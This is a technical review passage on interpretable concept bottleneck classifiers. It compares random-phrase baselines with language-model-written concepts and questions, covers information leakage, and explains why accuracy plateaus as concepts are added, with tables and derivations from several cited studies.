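This control comes from *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image classification. The paper uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, so that a photo and a fitting description get similar vectors. A concept score is the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a phrase's vector, and a linear classifier predicts the image's label from all its scores. Some phrases were visual attributes written by the language model GPT-3, such as "yellow head". Each control phrase was one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary.

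| Dataset | Random, 4 phrases | GPT-3, 4 phrases | Random, 512 phrases | GPT-3, 512 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

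With 512 phrases, random phrases are almost as accurate as GPT-3's attributes. The largest difference in the table is 2.85 points, on birds, which is too large to be sampling noise with about 5,800 test photos. On the other four datasets, the difference is below one point. Halving the number of random phrases to 256 hardly lowers the accuracy on birds, but with 64 it falls sharply, while 64 GPT-3 attributes still reach 64.25%.

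LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck, uses 50 attributes per class by default, or 10,000 for the same 200 bird species. That is about twenty times the number at which random phrases are nearly as accurate as meaningful attributes. High accuracy with 10,000 attributes is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier uses what the attributes describe.

The version of CLIP in this experiment, ViT-B/32, produces vectors of 512 numbers, so near parity occurs when there are as many phrases as dimensions. Yan and colleagues conjecture that the vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular to one another, and measuring an image vector along 512 perpendicular directions would preserve all its information. They also tried phrases that combine one to three colours with the word "wings". These did better than random phrases when there were few phrases, because they relate to birds, but worse when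 there were many, because their vectors all point in similar directions.

The comparison at small sizes may reflect selection as well as meaning. Yan and colleagues appear to have selected the GPT-3 attributes with their search method, which uses labelled images, whereas they describe simply generating the random phrases. Eight selected attributes give 31.67% accuracy on birds, but eight drawn at random from the same GPT-3 pool give only 7.02%, so a search among nonsense phrases might have found some useful ones too. A change of prompt provides better evidence that meaning matters in short lists. When they asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features of each species, accuracy with eight attributes fell from 31.67% to 19.64%.

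### Why enough random concepts can copy an embedding

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the parity at 512. Let $z$ be a dense embedding of $d$ numbers, and let $k$ random concepts produce the scores $W_c z$, where every entry of the matrix $W_c$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Take any linear classifier on the dense embedding, $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, and fit the best linear function of the $k$ scores to copy it. The expected squared error of the copy satisfies

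$$E(k) \le \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2, & k<d,\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embedding in the direction where it varies most.

In the proof, the copy gives the scores weights $u$, so it computes $u^\top W_c z$, a linear function of $z$ with weight vector $W_c^\top u$. Changing $u$ can produce any combination of the $k$ rows of $W_c$, and these combinations form a random $k$-dimensional subspace. The copy's constant term removes any difference in the average, which leaves the variance of $(w - W_c^\top u)^\top z$. That variance is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared distance between $w$ and $W_c^\top u$.

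The smallest possible distance is the one between $w$ and its projection onto the subspace. Because the subspace has a random orientation, the projection has on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the squared distance makes up the rest. When $k = d$, the subspace is the whole space, so the distance is zero.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional embedding $(z_1, z_2)$ has the scores $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ on two meaningless concepts. Half the sum of the scores is $z_1$ and half their difference is $z_2$, so a linear classifier on the scores can make the same predictions as any linear classifier on the original embedding.

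For $d = 512$, the factor $1 - k/d$ is 0.875 with 64 random concepts, 0.5 with 256 and 0 with 512. If the embedding varies equally in every direction, the bound is exact, and the factor is the share of the classifier's variance that the copy misses. But 256 random phrases classified birds almost as well as 512, although a copy that missed half the variance would be a poor substitute. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, so a fit that gets the main directions right has a much smaller error than the bound. A classifier also only has to give the correct species the highest score, which many different weight vectors may do, so it doesn't need to copy the dense one.

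The bound for $k < d$ doesn't strictly apply to CLIP's phrase vectors, because they are not drawn from a normal distribution. Exact recovery at $k = d$ requires much less than the theorem assumes: the $d$ directions must be linearly independent, but they need not be close to perpendicular. When directions are nearly parallel, as with the phrases about wings, the fit would need huge weights to exploit tiny differences between scores, and regularisation and limited training data prevent this.

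AnglE's vectors have 1,024 numbers, and CQG-MBQA has 9,614 questions. If CQG-MBQA's answers were graded linear scores of those vectors, a linear classifier on the answers could match any linear classifier on AnglE, even if the questions were gibberish.

### Random yes/no answers

CQG-MBQA's answers are binary, and this thresholding prevents exact recovery of the text's vector. A yes shows which side of a boundary the vector is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

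Suppose the embedding is normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, the random directions are perpendicular to one another, and the answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. Each score then has a correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, with its yes/no answer. A linear model can therefore explain $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the score's variance from the answer.

| Random concepts ($d = 512$) | Classifier's variance recovered, graded scores | Classifier's variance recovered, yes/no answers |
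|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.5% | 8% |
| 256 | 50% | 32% |
| 512 | 100% | 64% |

This space has at most 512 perpendicular directions, but adding more random directions still helps a little because each new boundary cuts the space in a different place. The recovered share keeps approaching 100% without reaching it.

Yes/no answers from random directions also work for plain comparison, without any fitting. Two vectors get different answers when the random boundary passes between them. If the angle between them is $\theta$ degrees, this happens with probability $p = \theta/180$. The share of differing answers among $m$ random bits therefore estimates the angle, with a standard error of

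$$180^\circ \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

Computer scientists call this random-hyperplane hashing, and Moses Charikar proposed it in 2002 as a quick way to estimate similarity. The cosine formula for 0/1 vectors gives the same ranking, since its value for such bits is about $1 - p$.

A true disagreement rate of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The standard error is then about 2.5 degrees with 1,000 bits and 0.8 degrees with 10,000, since it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of bits.

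These errors give a reference curve for questions without meaning. Suppose the true angles between pairs of texts have a mean of 45 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the estimated angles have a standard error of $s$ degrees, they correlate with the true angles at about $1/\sqrt{1 + (s/10)^2}$.

| Random bits ($m$) | Standard error | Correlation with the true angles |
|---|---|---|
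| 10 | 24.6° | 0.38 |
| 100 | 7.8° | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.5° | 0.97 |
| 3,000 | 1.4° | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.8° | 0.997 |

The curve rises steeply and is almost flat by 3,000 bits. CQG-MBQA's similarity score levels off at about the same point, but at a lower height. Random bits converge on AnglE's ranking of the pairs, so around 10,000 of them should score close to AnglE's 85.93, although the exact number needed depends on how much the real angles vary. CQG-MBQA scores 77.60 with 9,614 questions. If this estimate is right, meaningless bits would score higher than the readable questions, and one way to narrow the gap would be to make the answers behave more like random bits.

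There is some direct evidence that random bits carry a lot of information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than one might expect. The paper links this to the low dimension of the data, since images of digits vary in relatively few ways. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, not the team behind CQG-MBQA) cites that paper for the finding that adding meaningless yes/no concepts can improve a classifier's accuracy.

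### Measuring information leakage

Random concepts are an extreme case of information leakage, where concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names express. Leakage can also affect sensible concepts. In an example from Sun, Yuan and colleagues, a classifier distinguishes dogs from cats using only the concepts "head" and "tail". Both animals have heads and tails, but if the concept model gives slightly higher "tail" scores to photos of dogs, the classifier can use that difference.

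There are two ways to turn this into a number, and they disagree about yes/no answers. Both use the conditional mutual information

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

which is the reduction in uncertainty about the label $y$ from learning the scores $\hat c$ when one already knows $c$. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), $c$ stands for the hard, yes/no version of the concepts, so leakage is whatever the graded scores add to it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take $c$ to be the true concepts. Yes/no answers can then leak too, if the answering model's mistakes are related to the label.

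Suppose the label is whether a product review is positive, half of the reviews are positive, and one question is whether the review mentions the packaging. None of the reviews does, so the correct answer is always no, but the answering model outputs yes for 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. Its answers reduce the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72, so the leakage is 0.28 bits by Makonnen and colleagues' definition. Comparing graded with hard answers would not detect this leakage, because the hard answers are themselves wrong.

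Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of hard (yes/no) concept values in controlled experiments. In one dataset, the inputs are points in a plane that form four clouds, and the concept is whether a point lies in the upper or lower half. The clouds are labeled 0, 1, 0 and 1 from bottom to top, so knowing the half doesn't help to predict the label. Accuracy was 49.5% with yes/no values, no better than guessing, and 85.6% with graded values. The graded score rises roughly with height, so it helps to separate all four clouds.

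They also repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with handwritten digits. The only two concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the label is whether the digit is odd or even. The data excludes every 3 and 4, so the true answer to both is always no. Graded scores still predicted the label with 67.3% accuracy (Mahinpei and colleagues had reported about 69%), compared with 50.5% for yes/no values.

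With the 3s and 4s left in, the accuracy was 64.2% with graded values and 59.6% with yes/no values. The concepts determine the label for about a fifth of the digits, and the rest have to be guessed, so the concepts' names can account for an accuracy of about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The yes/no accuracy matches this, and the graded accuracy is about four points higher.

Graded scores can also have an advantage without leakage. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept is ambiguous for one of the two labels, so uncertainty about the concept is legitimate evidence about the label. Accuracy was 51.9% with hard values and 99.7% with graded values. To keep the uncertainty without the leakage, they ran the concept model many times with random parts switched off, recorded a yes or no each time and averaged the answers. This gave an accuracy of 95.2% on the ambiguous data and 49.7%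 on the four clouds, where anything well above 50% would have been leakage.

Hard values may reduce accuracy less when there are many concepts. For each bird photo, Yan and colleagues set the 32 highest attribute scores to 1 and the rest to 0, and got 48.96%. Keeping those 32 scores unrounded gave 49.43%, so nearly all the information in them came from which attributes scored highest. Both results are far below the 67.64% from 512 full sets of scores, so discarding the lower scores seems to reduce accuracy more than rounding the high ones.

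Leakage is hard to measure on real data because researchers need the true concepts and a good estimate of both uncertainties. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. They estimate leakage as the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but some were negative, although leakage itself can't be. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. This doesn't contradict the theorem about random concepts, because the extra concepts here have true values, and whatever those values reveal about the label doesn't count as leakage.

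### Random concepts with few weights per class

A classifier with few non-zero weights can't combine hundreds of scores to rebuild the embedding. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing concept bottlenecks at a low NEC (the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class). On CIFAR-10, they compare random concepts with their own VLG-CBM. At a high NEC, even random concepts come close to the best accuracy. As NEC falls, the accuracy of random concepts drops quickly, while VLG-CBM's barely changes. At an NEC of 5, random concepts score 67.55% and VLG-CBM scores 88.55%.

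Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. VLG-CBM scores almost 79 points higher than that, but only 21 points higher than random concepts with equally few weights per class, so random concepts still do surprisingly well. They do worse on datasets with more classes, except with one encoder.

| Dataset and encoder | Random concepts available | Accuracy at NEC = 5 | Average accuracy, NEC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
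| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 1,024 | 67.55 | 77.45 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 1,024 | 29.52 | 47.21 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 4,096 | 18.04 | 39.63 |
| CUB birds, CLIP | 512 | 25.37 | 40.13 |
| CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 512 | 68.91 | 73.44 |

The exception is ResNet-18, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues use a version already trained on these bird species. With five weights per class, random concepts on its features score 15 points higher than LF-CBM, a concept bottleneck with meaningful concepts, and only seven points lower than VLG-CBM. Training on the species has probably made the features of each species' photos cluster tightly, so a few arbitrary directions can separate them from the rest. A low NEC therefore limits leakage much less when the encoder has already learned the task.

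NEC also does not limit the size of the pool. There are about $2.9 \times 10^{11}$ ways to choose five of 512 random concepts, and the fit can choose a different five for each class. If the 512 directions are perpendicular and the embedding varies equally in all of them, five picked at random recover about 1% of a classifier's variance, while the best five recover about 8%.

This freedom makes some comparisons at equal NEC unfair. Yan and colleagues' method connects every concept to every class, so Srivastava and colleagues had to cut its whole list to five concepts to reach an NEC of 5. The method then scored 3.63% on birds with CLIP, far below the random baseline's 25.37%, but the random baseline drew on a list of 512 concepts.

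### Answers that don't come from the embedding

If a model computes answers from the dense embedding, random directions would also produce a rising accuracy curve, so the rise doesn't show that the questions' meanings carry the information. This applies most clearly to the version of Tang and colleagues' method that marks the 256 questions closest to a text, because it compares dense vectors as Yan and colleagues do. One could replace its medical questions with random phrases and keep the rest of the method the same.

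One list may also outscore another of similar length for reasons other than the meaning of its questions. CQG-MBQA's questions might beat the longer QA-Emb list only because they cover more varied directions. In large numbers, random phrases beat the phrases about wings for that reason, and nobody would attribute their advantage to what they mean.

The objection is much weaker when a language model reads the text to answer each question, as in Benara and colleagues' brain experiments. No fixed matrix $W_c$ turns the BERT embedding used for comparison into Mistral's answers, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the answers can contain information that the embedding lacks. Nonsense questions would also be a much weaker control here, because a model asked whether a sentence is "umbrella seventeen" would probably answer no every time, which adds only a column of zeros.

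Reading the text doesn't rule out leakage through mistakes, as in the example about packaging. A correct answer may also predict the target for a reason unrelated to the question's topic. For example, a question about dialogue could predict brain responses because the storyteller changes voice when quoting someone. Singh and colleagues' synthetic stories are stronger evidence on this point than any accuracy curve, because the researchers deliberately varied the topic, one question at a time.

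CQG-MBQA's trained classifiers fall between the two cases. Their only input is AnglE's vector, but they closely imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, so most of their answers reflect a reading of the text. However, when they answer yes, GPT-4o-mini answers no a quarter of the time. If those mistakes tend to occur on texts that AnglE places close together, they would raise the similarity score while making the individual answers less accurate.

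## Classifiers that select a small set of concepts

Hundreds of random words can classify images almost as well as meaningful attributes, so matching a dense classifier with only a few dozen concepts is stronger evidence that the concepts matter. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM reached 88.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an NEC of 5, or at most 50 concepts for the ten classes. The same NEC allows many more concepts when there are more classes, but other methods limit the total number.

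### How AnyBottle chooses its concepts

Stammer and colleagues take AnyBottle's candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents a dense vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the vector from them. For images, the dictionary has 8,192 entries, of which 12 are active for any one patch. Each entry is a candidate concept, and an image's score on it is the highest activation over all patches. The entries have no names or written questions at this stage, so the results are evidence about how small a vocabulary can be, but they don't test how well questions would work.

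The dense classifier in this comparison, called the teacher, is a small network that predicts the label from the same dense embedding. The goal of the concept search is to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Each round adds the concept with the highest score $s_j$, which measures how well the concept's activations align with the residual. The residual is the part of the teacher's outputs that a least-squares fit on the concepts chosen so far does not capture.

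Suppose the residuals for one class on four images are 2, −1, −1 and 0. A concept active only on the first image scores 2, however strong its activation, because the score divides by the overall size of the concept's activations. A concept equally active on the first three images scores zero, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A concept already on the list also scores zero, because least squares has removed everything it could explain from the residual, and a near-copy scores close to zero for the same reason. This protects the list against duplicates such as the two questions about locations in the 29-question model of brain responses.

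Scoring all 8,192 candidates in every round would be slow, so the search takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds patches that influence the teacher but not the current concepts. Only concepts active on those patches can enter the shortlist of 30. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, round 11 added a toothed chain, which helped recognise chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

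The search stops when any of four conditions holds:

- No remaining candidate has a high enough score.
- Validation accuracy is within a set tolerance of the teacher's.
- Neither validation accuracy nor the share of the teacher's variance that the concepts explain has improved for a set number of rounds.
- The search reaches its limit on rounds.

It then returns the list with the best validation accuracy. The length of the list depends partly on these settings. On Machines-15, which has 15 types of vehicle and machine, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.2 shortened the list from 143 to 89 concepts and lowered test accuracy by 0.8 points.

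### Concepts kept and accuracy against the teacher

The gaps below are the teacher's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) minus AnyBottle's, so a negative gap means AnyBottle scored higher. AnyBottle's concepts are graded by default, but Stammer and colleagues also tested yes/no versions.

| Dataset | Classes | Graded concepts | Gap | Yes/no concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
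| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | −0.3 | 90 | −0.1 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 10 | 37 | 1.8 | 89 | −0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | 0.3 | 79 | 1.2 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | −0.3 | 141 | 0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | −1.1 | 335 | −0.7 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | 2.2 | 465 | 4.6 |

Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. Dogs-10 has 500 test photos, so a gap of 1.8 points is a difference of nine photos. The gap on skin lesions is the clearest exception, especially with yes/no concepts. Averaged over the six datasets, switching from graded to yes/no concepts lengthens the list from 145 to 200 and widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.9 points. The yes/no figures are more relevant to question-answer embeddings.

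Selecting concepts by score mainly shortens the list. When Stammer and colleagues instead chose concepts at random from the same dictionary, the average gap to the teacher on the five datasets other than ISIC-7 was about 0.1 points, but the lists averaged 192 concepts instead of 85. On ISIC-7, the random list had 428 concepts and fell 11.7 points behind the teacher. Matching the teacher on the five easier datasets therefore doesn't show that the search found the right concepts, since a longer random list does equally well.

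On ISIC-7, the dictionary matters as much as the search. Stammer and colleagues first train the autoencoder on general images, then fine-tune it for each task so that the teacher gives similar outputs for the original and reconstructed embeddings. Without fine-tuning, the gap on skin lesions was 12.4 points. Written questions have no direct equivalent of this fine-tuning, because changing what a question measures means writing a different question.

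AnyBottle's accuracy rises quickly as concepts are added, then flattens. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, it reaches 90% of its own final accuracy (not the teacher's) with 27 concepts or fewer, and 98% with a few more. On ISIC-7, it needs 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

The two text datasets are AG News, which has four news topics, and PubMed-20k, where the label is a sentence's role in a medical abstract. One teacher is a small network trained on a language model's embeddings. The other is a smaller language model, Gemma-3-1B, prompted to name the class without training on the task.

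| Dataset and teacher | Concepts kept | Needed for 90% of final accuracy | Needed for 95% | AnyBottle | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained network | 94 | 63 | 64 | 90.36 | 90.54 |
| PubMed-20k, trained network | 100 | 47 | 62 | 76.03 | 76.05 |
| AG News, prompted model | 30 | 27 | 30 | 70.50 | 69.68 |
| PubMed-20k, prompted model | 23 | 20 | 23 | 43.81 | 27.88 |

With the trained network, about a hundred concepts match the teacher's accuracy almost exactly. With the prompted model, AnyBottle exceeds its teacher's accuracy with even fewer concepts, but only because the teacher performs poorly. A linear classifier on the prompted model's whole dictionary scores 88.25% on AG News and 70.92% on PubMed-20k. The concept pool therefore contains far more information about the labels than the short lists capture, which can't be seen from the negative gap between the teacher's accuracy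 and AnyBottle's.

The jump in accuracy from 63 to 64 concepts on AG News may come from nested dropout, which cuts off the list of concepts at random lengths during training. According to the paper's main text, these lengths are drawn uniformly from all possible ones, but its table of settings gives only powers of two and the full length. If the table is right, 64 is one of the few lengths the predictor was trained on, and accuracy might rise with fewer concepts if a separate predictor were trained for each size.

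### Using fewer concepts for easy inputs

AnyBottle can stop early on an input once the probability of the leading class exceeds a threshold. In Stammer and colleagues' examples, this probability passes 90% after two concepts for a photo of a gorilla and after three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it reaches 50% after five concepts and 95% after 14. These counts include only concepts that are active in the photo, so the program may have checked others in between.

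Stammer and colleagues illustrate early stopping with individual photos but don't report the average number of concepts read at each threshold or the accuracy lost. A predictor can also be confident but wrong, in which case stopping early reduces the number of concepts to read without correcting the prediction.

Early stopping reduces the number of autoencoder activations that must be read, but not the computation, because one pass produces them all. It could save much more when a language model answers the questions, because each answer may require a separate call. But it suits only classifiers, since a cosine comparison requires answers to the same questions for both texts.

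### Names added after the search

A language-model agent names each selected concept by examining the images that activate it and testing altered versions of them. This is practical for a few dozen concepts, but the names can still be wrong. The agent named one Imagenette concept after fuel nozzles and car fuel inlets, although the concept also responds to gripped, handle-like parts that more plausibly belong to chainsaws. Written questions avoid this problem because their meaning is fixed in advance, though the answers to them may be wrong.

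For text, Stammer and colleagues measure how well the descriptions fit the concepts. A language model describes each concept from the documents that activate it most, then uses only that description to predict the concept's activation on other documents. With the trained teacher, predictions and activations correlate at 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on PubMed-20k, so a description accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its concept's activation. The classifier matches the teacher almost perfectly when it uses the activations themselves, but it would probably do worse with only the descriptions.

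### Four to ten questions put to a language model

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, select actual yes/no questions. Their method, BC-LLM, fixes the number of questions $K$ in advance and keeps revising the list. It drops one question, and a language model proposes replacements after seeing which key phrases best predict the labels in half of the training data. The model then answers the new questions for every input, and the other half of the data decides whether a replacement stays. In the version with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

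$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{p(y_{\text{other}} \mid y_{\text{seen}}, \text{new list})}{p(y_{\text{other}} \mid y_{\text{seen}}, \text{old list})},\ 1\right\}.$$

The new list always replaces the old one if it makes the labels in the other half more probable. If it makes them 0.4 times as probable, it replaces the old one 40% of the time. Unlike greedy addition, this procedure can undo an early choice, so it would eventually find the best pair of questions in the failed-drug-trial example, where that pair doesn't include the best single question.

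Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure settles on the best lists of size $K$ as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. This amounts to reaching the frontier at $K$, measured by likelihood instead of accuracy. They assume that the procedure runs until it settles, but in their experiments it goes through the list at most five times.

The bird photo experiment divides the 200 species into 37 tasks, one per family, and uses four to ten questions per task. The language model isn't told that the labels are species.

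| Classifier | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM, 4 to 10 questions per family | 68.0 | 61.4–74.7 |
| ResNet50 (dense) | 66.4 | 61.3–71.6 |
| Concept bottleneck on 312 human-annotated features | 65.8 | 59.1–72.5 |
| Concept bottleneck on 370 questions suggested in advance | 55.5 | 48.8–62.3 |

BC-LLM and the dense classifier are about equally accurate, since their intervals overlap almost completely. BC-LLM's small lead disappeared when it used a different language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and scored 66.5%. ResNet50 is also a fairly weak baseline. Feng and colleagues trained only its last layer on the birds, and they report that it easily overfitted the small training sets. The 370 questions gave much lower accuracy than the questions BC-LLM wrote for each family, which suggests that a larger pool doesn't make up for poorly matched questions.

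BC-LLM bases each prediction on more questions than the four to ten in a single list, because it combines the predictions of the last 20 lists from its search. Each list differs from the one before by at most one question, so 20 lists of four can contain up to 23 different questions. In a model that predicted hospital readmission from clinical notes, $K$ was 4, but the published summary shows ten questions, some in most of the lists and others in only a few.

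That model combined the questions with an existing risk score based on laboratory and other tabular data. It raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen readmitted patient gets a higher predicted risk than one who wasn't readmitted. The comparison didn't include a dense text classifier, so the result doesn't measure the gap. Feng and colleagues typically use no more than 20 questions, and their main experiments don't vary $K$ on a fixed task, so their results are separate points rather than a curve of accuracy against $K$.

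### Up to thirty questions about a text

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Text Bottleneck Model, which starts with an empty list of questions, adds them one at a time and never revises them. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 is given texts that the current classifier gets wrong and proposes a concept, which is kept if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training texts. Each question usually has several possible answers. For restaurant reviews, the variety of the menu may be wide (+1), low (−1), unclear (0) or not mentioned (0). The answers to 30 such questions can therefore carry more information than 30 yes/no answers.

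The table shows accuracy on the nine classification tasks. Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned both DeBERTa, a dense encoder, and GPT-3.5. The last column shows the accuracy of GPT-4 itself, prompted with up to ten labelled examples.

| Task | Text Bottleneck Model | DeBERTa | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6 | 82.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| Product reviews | 97.2 | 92.4 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
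| Sentiment of poems | 80.0 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 62.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4 | 51.2 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Patent categories | 46.4 | 48.8 | 60.4 | 47.4 |
| Purpose of a citation | 72.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Fake news | 75.5 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| Partisan news | 80.4 | 77.6 | 85.2 | 80.8 |

On reviews and poems, classifiers that use at most 30 questions come within two points of the best competitor. They trail fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by 14 points on patents and by almost 20 on fake news. The comparison with DeBERTa makes the questions look better than they are on some tasks, because DeBERTa had to learn from about 250 labelled texts, while GPT-4 could use its existing knowledge to answer the questions. This probably explains the 35-point lead over DeBERTa in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task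 on which GPT-4 does equally well without the questions.

With about 250 test texts per task, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so small differences in accuracy mean little. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the small samples to the cost of querying GPT-4 several times for each text. In the later *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues avoid such queries by using a small language model, and they keep adding concepts to try to make the set complete.

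The fake-news gap may be due more to unreliable answers than to the number of questions. GPT-4's answers matched those of human annotators 82% of the time on average for restaurant reviews, but only 57% for fake news. One of the fake-news concepts concerned fact-checking, which GPT-4 judged without access to outside sources. More questions of this kind would produce more unreliable answers.

Some questions come close to asking for the label itself. Ludan and colleagues examined the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% directly performed the task and 25% repeated earlier concepts. They call the first problem leakage, but it differs from the information leakage described for random concepts because the concept's name states what it measures. Concepts that perform the task still affect the accuracy curve. In five runs on restaurant ratings, the two with the lowest errors (0.29 and 0.36,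 compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for the others) included concepts such as "Overall Restaurant Quality". One question that asks for the rating can replace many about food and service, but it explains little about how the classifier reached its prediction.

Allowing more questions can also lower accuracy. When Ludan and colleagues cut the training set for restaurant ratings to 50 reviews, performance in all three runs improved up to about five concepts and then declined. The later concepts were often too specific, such as whether a menu misrepresented the food, and 50 examples were too few to estimate stable weights.

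### Fine distinctions and many classes

The number of classes doesn't predict how many concepts AnyBottle keeps. It keeps 34 concepts for ten easy classes, 166 for 102 kinds of flower and 447 for seven kinds of skin lesion. The flower count is partly a result of the method's design, because the search may begin with one concept per class when a task has many classes. The skin lesion task has subtle differences between classes, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher, and Stammer and colleagues' results don't show how much each contributes to the high count.

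Fine distinctions don't always require many concepts. For dog breeds, a classifier with 37 graded concepts comes within two points of the teacher, and one with 89 yes/no concepts matches it. Sentiment is even easier, probably because each answer is separate evidence for or against a positive rating, which suits a weighted sum. Ludan and colleagues suggest that fake news is harder to break down this way because a claim's accuracy may depend on when someone made it.

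Both text studies use AG News. The bottleneck with at most 30 questions scores about five points below DeBERTa, while AnyBottle, with 94 concepts, scores 0.2 points below its teacher. The larger number of concepts may explain part of this difference, but AnyBottle's concepts are also graded activations computed from the teacher's own embedding, and the two studies trained on different amounts of data.

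None of these experiments matched a dense classifier on hundreds of classes with only tens of concepts. Feng and colleagues' bird result assumes that the bird's family is already known, and their 37 classifiers together use between 148 and 370 questions at any one time if none repeats. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues' M-CBM still used 2,343 concepts at an NEC of 5.

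## Why accuracy stops rising as questions are added

Accuracy tends to rise steeply as questions are added and then flatten, at around 3,000 questions for general text similarity. This can happen for four reasons: new answers may overlap with earlier ones, the answering model may get answers wrong, yes-or-no answers don't show how strongly a property applies, and the list may lack questions on the relevant subject. Adding more questions from the same source can make up for random mistakes and, inefficiently, for the missing information about strength. It does little about overlap, mistakes that recur across questions, or subjects the source never covers.

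### Overlap between questions

Suppose that each of $m$ answers is a noisy reading of one quantity, such as how similar two texts are. Each reading has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so their average has the variance

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

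The average of $n$ uncorrelated readings would have the variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent answers:

$$n = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

| Answers ($m$) | $\rho$ = 0.1 | $\rho$ = 0.01 | $\rho$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 to 1,000 answers adds the equivalent of less than one independent answer, and any number of answers is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

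Plain cosine similarity is close to such an average because it gives every question the same weight. A fitted linear model can do better. For example, whether a review contains superlatives depends on the writer's opinion and on the writer's general tendency to exaggerate. Whether the writer exaggerates about unrelated matters depends only on that tendency. Averaging the two answers mixes the opinion with the tendency, but a fitted model can give the second question a negative weight and cancel the tendency out. The formula therefore illustrates why curves flatten, but it can't predict the curve for a fitted model.

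The usual way to reduce overlap is to compare the wording of the questions and drop near-duplicates. This misses pairs of questions that are worded differently but have similar answers, such as whether a text mentions a hospital and whether it describes a patient's treatment. Comparing the answers on a sample of texts would catch such pairs.

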